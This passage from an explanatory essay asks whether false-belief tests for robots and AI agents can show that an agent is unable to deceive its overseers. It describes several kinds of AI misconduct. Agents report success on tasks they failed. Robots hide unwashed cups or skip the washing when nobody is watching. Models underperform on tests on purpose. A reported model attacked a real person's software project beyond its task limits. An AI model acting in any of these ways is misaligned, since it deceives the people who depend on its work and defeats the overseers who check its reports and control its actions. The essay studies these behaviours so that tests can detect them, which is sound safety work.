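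Ana's belief matches the block's previous position in both trials, so the probe may be tracking that position rather than her belief. To check this, the tester can run further trials where Ana stays for the last move. A probe for her belief should then read "middle". If it reads "left" or "right", it has found the previous position. The tester should also confirm that the robot can tell from the images when Ana is watching.

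Some recent benchmarks could supply richer scenes. In *SpatialToM* (2026), one agent watches another explore a room and answers questions about which objects the other has seen and still remembers. In *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (2026), an agent with a partial first-person view must predict where another agent believes it is.

The experiment also needs a control for movement. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a trial in which a vision-language agent's stated belief did not match its final movement, and attributes the mismatch to the agent's confusion about directions from its own viewpoint. A tester who measured only the movement could mistake that error for a missing belief, so the tester should first check that the robot can reach each cup when told which one to choose.

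## What belief tracking implies for deception and oversight

A robot that knows Ana is wrong about where her keys are can bring them to her. It could also use that knowledge to keep her mistaken. Overseers, meaning the people or systems that check an agent's conduct, can have false beliefs too. This suggests an argument for treating a failed belief test as reassuring:

1. To deceive an overseer on purpose, an agent needs a model of what the overseer sees and believes.
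2. An agent that fails false-belief tests lacks that model.
3. An agent that fails the tests therefore cannot deceive an overseer on purpose.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is true only if "on purpose" has a narrow meaning, and the second is often false. Even if the conclusion were true, the agent could still mislead people in other ways.

### Misleading people without modelling their beliefs

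*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025), a survey of the field, defines deception by its effects. A sender deceives a receiver when its signal leads the receiver to form a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, and the receiver then acts reasonably on that belief in a way that benefits the sender. Under this definition, the sender needs some record of the facts but doesn't need to track what the receiver believes. The survey adds that cognitive scientists usually tie deception to theory of mind, which would make belief tracking a requirement almost by definition.

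Language-model agents already mislead users in ways that may need no model of the user. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 office tasks with obstacles, such as a broken tool or a missing file. They counted an agent as deceptive if

success according to its report > success according to its actions

where each side is 1 for success and 0 for failure. When the agent couldn't open the file it was supposed to read, Kimi-K2 gave an answer without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of tasks. GPT-4.1 did best, at 27.5%.

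The formula does not refer to the user's beliefs. An agent would behave this way if its training had simply rewarded confident, complete answers. Strict output formats made the behaviour more common, which fits this explanation because an agent that must reply with a single letter has little room to report a fault. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have different rates.

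A robot can mislead with its movements as well. Suppose Ana asks a robot to wash some cups by hand and put them in a cupboard. Three robots that leave cups unwashed might need very different abilities:

| What the robot does | What it has to track |
|---|---|
| Pushes dirty cups to the back of the cupboard, because training rewarded a tidy camera image | What has earned a reward |
| Skips the washing whenever nobody can see the sink | Who can see the sink |
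| Skips the washing only if Ana wrongly thinks she watched it and so won't check the cups | What Ana believes |

Only the robot in the last row needs to track a belief. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "shallow" deception, in which an agent pursues a rewarded substitute for the real goal, from "deep" strategic deception.

Robot-safety researchers usually discuss these cases together. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cleaning robot that sweeps rubbish under a rug, and warn that robots could act differently around people or change their surroundings to reduce oversight. These examples are possible risks, not experimental results, and none of them requires belief tracking. A robot might learn to leave boxes in front of a camera only because people interrupted it less often afterwards.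 Sinha and colleagues add that some deception is harmless, such as hiding a phone from a toddler.

A robot could even mislead Ana as part of a plan without representing her beliefs. Suppose the robot has learned that she comes over when the front row of cups looks dirty and stays away when the row looks clean. If it searches for a way to avoid interruptions, it will put the clean cups in front. It chooses this action for its effect on Ana, so the action is deliberate in an ordinary sense, but it predicts only her behaviour. This is the behaviour-rule objection applied to deception. The first premise therefore holds only if "on purpose" means that the agent aims to change or exploit a belief.

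Evidence from young children also counts against the argument. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which two- and three-year-olds misled others by removing a true trail or laying a false one, before they could lie reliably in words. Many children of that age fail the standard false-belief task. The task may underestimate them, in which case failing it doesn't show that they lack a model of other people's beliefs, and this counts against the second premise. If they do lack one, then deliberate misleading doesn't require it, which counts against the first.

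### Why a failed test may not show inability

As in the hidden-object tests, a capable agent can fail because of poor vision or a confusing prompt, and it may do better through another channel. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six vision-language models on 11 tasks in which something in the scene made an ordinary request dangerous. Each task had six forms, from a chat question to control of a simulated robot arm, and the information about the danger was available in all of them. Unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm, and the increase came from the three models with downloadable weights. *SayDo* doesn't test belief tracking, but it shows that results from one interface may not hold in another. A model that fails a false-belief test on camera images might pass with written descriptions, and could still mislead an overseer in a written report.

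An agent might also fail a belief test deliberately. Chen, Fang and colleagues cite studies in which language models hid their capabilities. If an agent fails the test in order to look harmless, it is acting on a prediction of what the tester will conclude, so it would be wrong to infer from the failure that it can't track beliefs.

Scores far below chance can be a warning sign. In a test with three cups, an agent that guesses will get three or fewer of 30 trials right only about 0.3% of the time, so an agent that scores this low is probably using information about the correct answer. But an agent that always predicts Ana will go to the object's real location also scores zero when her belief is false, so the tester also needs trials in which her belief is true.

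If an agent deliberately underperforms by choosing at random, its score will look the same as that of an agent without the ability. The tester could briefly train it on separate examples, since a sudden jump in its score would suggest that it already had the ability. A probe might also find Ana's belief in the agent's internal activity, but the belief-action gap shows that an agent can encode a fact and fail to use it for reasons other than deception.

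### MineAmongUs, a game with hidden roles

Ahn and colleagues introduced MineAmongUs in August 2026 to study deception in both speech and movement. It is a version of the party game Among Us set in the three-dimensional world of Minecraft. Vision-language models control all eight players. Two are secretly imposters, who try to eliminate the six crewmates while the crewmates complete tasks around the map. At meetings, the players talk and can vote someone out. The imposters also win if the game reaches its limit of 200 steps.

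The rules require the imposters to deceive, so the game can measure how well a model deceives when that is its role, but not whether it would deceive without being instructed to.

Two of the researchers annotated 48 games and identified 23 types of deceptive behaviour, ranging from false statements to pretending to do ordinary work. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, then labelled the behaviour in other games. The two annotators agreed with each other with a Cohen's kappa of 0.792, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between people and the model was 0.709, which the paper describes as a kappa in its introduction but as a Spearman correlation in its methods section. The Spearman correlation between the two annotators was 0.803, so on either reading the model agreed with people somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

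The labels are also weaker evidence of a model's purpose than this agreement suggests. To label movements, the judge read private notes on what each imposter was trying to do. For attacks and some other actions, the game software filled in these notes from a template, so a label may reflect the researchers' script instead of the model's own reasoning.

The researchers compared two forms of memory over 192 games. One kept a list of recent events. The other used an extra language model to maintain a written record of beliefs about each player. For imposters, this record included who suspected them. Imposters tended to win more often with the simple list, but the difference was not statistically significant.

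Tracking beliefs may still be useful for deception despite this result. Agents with either type of memory also saw the chat history and a running suspicion score for every player, so even those with the simple list had social information. Winning is also a crude measure of whether anyone was fooled. The crewmates won 105 of the 192 games, 98 by finishing their tasks and only seven by voting out the imposters. So few wins by vote could mean that the imposters were convincing or that the crewmates were bad at identifying them.

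A more dramatic result came from limiting the imposters to a first-person view with no lasting record of where other players were. They made no successful attacks in ten games. It would be easy to conclude that deception collapses without state tracking, but the condition changed several things at once:

| | Usual setting | First-person setting |
|---|---|---|
| Players behind walls | Listed | Not listed |
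| Players outside the agent's field of view | Listed | Not listed |
| Maximum distance | About 96 blocks | 36 blocks |
| Last known positions | Kept | Discarded at each step |
| Chat history and suspicion scores | Kept | Kept |

The imposters lost a map of nearby players as well as their memory of positions, so they may have failed because they couldn't find anyone. Crewmates, whose job involves no deception, played just as badly under the same restriction, which suggests a general problem with navigation. To isolate the effect of memory, a tester could keep the first-person view in both conditions and restore the last known positions, but not the map, in one of them.

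The game also provides little evidence that the models worked out for themselves what others could see. Attacking when no witness was in view was the behaviour most closely correlated with winning (0.43), but the researchers had built a line-of-sight rule into the software. It prompted every imposter to check for onlookers before an attack and postponed the attack if it found any. The correlation is also partly built in, because imposters win mainly by making successful attacks.

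Ahn and colleagues say that their measurements describe deception within the game and may partly reflect general skill at playing it. In a separate set of 1,152 games with 12 models, the models that did well as imposters also tended to do well as crewmates (r = 0.71).

### Testing what an agent does when its overseer is mistaken

A false-belief test becomes a test of oversight when the overseer is the person with the false belief. In the washing-up example, Ana usually watches the sink by live video. In practice trials, the robot learns that she will test the cups for dirt if she knows she missed the washing, but not if she thinks she saw it. Skipping the washing saves time, so the robot can gain if Ana wrongly thinks she saw it.

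The tester then compares three conditions: Ana sees the sink live, knows the video is off, or mistakes a recording of an earlier wash for live video. In the last condition, the robot can tell that she is watching a recording.

| Policy | Ana watches live | Ana knows the video is off | Ana mistakes a recording for live video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | Washes | Washes | Washes |
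| Always takes the shortcut | Skips | Skips | Skips |
| Skips whenever nobody can see | Washes | Skips | Skips |
| Exploits Ana's false belief | Washes | Washes | Skips |

A tester who compared only the first two conditions would miss the last policy, because that robot washes the cups in both. Comparing only live video with the recording would not distinguish a line-of-sight rule from a belief-based policy, because both change from washing to skipping.

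The best control is another trial with the recording, in which someone tells Ana, within the robot's hearing, that it isn't live. The camera still can't see the sink, but Ana now knows this and will test the cups. The effect of her belief is

(skip rate when she is mistaken) − (skip rate when someone has corrected her)

If the robot skips the washing in 18 of 30 trials when Ana is mistaken and in 3 of 30 after the correction, the difference is 50 percentage points. A robot that responds only to lines of sight should show no difference. The tester should vary the source of the mistake, for example by pointing the camera at an identical sink in another room, to make it less likely that a narrow rule about recordings explains the result.

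The tester also has to confirm that the robot can wash cups, can tell a recording from live video, and has learned when Ana checks. The shortcut should be harmless, and the setup should prevent damage whatever the robot does.

If the robot washes the cups in every condition, it may be unable to track Ana's belief, or it may be able to but not exploit it. The tester can help distinguish these explanations by also recording whether the robot tells Ana that her video is a recording. If it warns her only when she is mistaken, it gives evidence of belief tracking without doing anything wrong. If the robot takes no shortcuts in 30 independent trials, its true rate of shortcuts could still be almost 10%.

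### When the agent suspects a test

In an oversight test, the experimenter is watching even when Ana isn't. If the robot suspects this, switching off Ana's video may not make it act as though nobody is watching.

Suppose a robot doesn't track Ana's beliefs. When she can't see the sink, it skips the washing 40% of the time if it doesn't suspect a test, and never if it does. A staged recording looks odd, so the robot suspects a test in 80% of trials that use one, compared with 10% of trials with the video off. It will therefore skip the washing in 8% of the recording trials and 36% of the video-off trials. The tester might conclude that the robot behaves better when Ana thinks she is watching, although her belief doesn't affect its behavior.

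Test awareness has already complicated a study of real misconduct. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the task's limits in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

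During the incident, the model described the project's maintainer as part of the exercise. In October 2026, AISI published a replay study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), that tested whether this explained the attack. The researchers restarted the task from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

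When the researchers asked Mythos 5 separately, after about four edits, it usually said that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. It still continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Its reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. For example, it took a file written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although people who use such assistants also have these files.

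Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the researchers were testing whether they act as intended, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the models believe are real.

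Suspicion can also increase misconduct in tests, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may see no harm in an attack. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it attempted delivery in 32%. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. Such suspicions can be wrong, as when Mythos 5 called a real person simulated.

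Counting how often a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified one 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of that suspicion, so the true rate during the task is uncertain. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that detecting a test is only weakly related to behaving differently in one, although it examines the change in behaviour closely in just one model. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that the kind of test a model suspects also matters, and that models are more likely to comply with a request if they think it tests their capabilities. Testers should therefore record what kind of test the agent suspected, as well as how often.

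Robot tests have the same problem. In early versions of SayDo, models often suspected a test when the danger appeared at once, so Alt put one or two ordinary jobs before it. In the finished benchmark, models suspected a test in 19% of dangerous episodes that needed a single answer and 6% of those in which they controlled a robot repeatedly. The models with downloadable weights acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But suspicion may not have caused the better behaviour, because a model that notices a danger is more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse.

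More realistic tests can help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test runs that models could not reliably distinguish from real use. The runs tested for sabotage of AI research, and AISI reports finding none in three Anthropic models. It also warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which these tests might not detect. For the washing-up test, the tester could make video failures and recordings a routine part of the practice trials, so that the critical trials don't stand out.

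### The cost of removing the ability

A robot needs belief tracking to notice that Ana is mistaken and help her, as in the test with the keys. Some teams in EnactToM failed because an agent didn't tell a partner what the partner needed to know. A developer might want to build robots without belief tracking because it may make some kinds of deception possible, but those robots would also be less able to help people.

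A robot could instead tell everyone everything it observes. That would correct some mistakes without tracking who believes what, but people would soon ignore a robot that announced every cup it moved. The robot would also reveal information that one person had given it in confidence.

Honest correction matters for safety as well as convenience. In SayDo's main tasks, the only safe response is to decline and tell a person about the danger. For instance, following one request would put a *Salmonella* culture in a fridge meant for laboratory supplies. In 73% of unsafe episodes, the models had identified the danger before acting. Removing a model's ability to work out what people know would not fix such failures and could make its warnings less useful.

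Chen, Fang and colleagues go further and claim that developers can't remove deception without damaging a model's core intelligence. That claim is too strong. The abilities do overlap, but an agent can know that Ana is mistaken and still tell her the truth. Their survey attributes deception to a combination of incentives, abilities and circumstances, so developers can change the incentives and circumstances and leave the ability in place. For example, they could stop rewarding reports that hide failures, or check finished work even when someone appears to have watched it being done.

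### How a result should change a safety assessment

Passing a belief-tracking test can be stronger evidence that an agent has the ability than failing is that it lacks it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor starts with a 50% probability that an agent can track an overseer's beliefs. Agents with the ability pass the test 70% of the time and otherwise fail because of poor vision, bad prompts or deliberate underperformance. Agents without it pass 5% of the time through some shortcut. By Bayes' rule, a pass would raise the probability to 93%, while a fail would lower it only to 24%. If good controls reduced failures among capable agents from 30% to 10%, a fail would lower the probability to about 10%.

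If an agent passes, the assessor can no longer rule out belief-based deception on the grounds that the agent is incapable of it. Passing is not evidence that the agent wants to deceive anyone, since the helper robot passes by being useful. The next step is to see how the agent behaves in the oversight test. If it takes more shortcuts when an overseer is mistaken, that is direct evidence of a problem, and live video alone is no longer enough of a safeguard. If its behavior stays the same, that is mildly reassuring, and more so if it showed no sign of suspecting a test.

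If an agent fails a well-controlled test of belief tracking, deception that relies on tracking others' beliefs is less likely in the tested setting. This result is no reason to relax checks for false reports, hidden messes or misconduct while nobody is looking, because those don't require belief tracking. It also applies to the whole system, not the model alone. In MineAmongUs, models that made no successful attacks from a first-person view could play the attacking role once the software gave them a map and a record of positions. Assessors who accept a failed test as evidence of safety should therefore repeat it whenever the developer adds a camera, a map or a longer memory.
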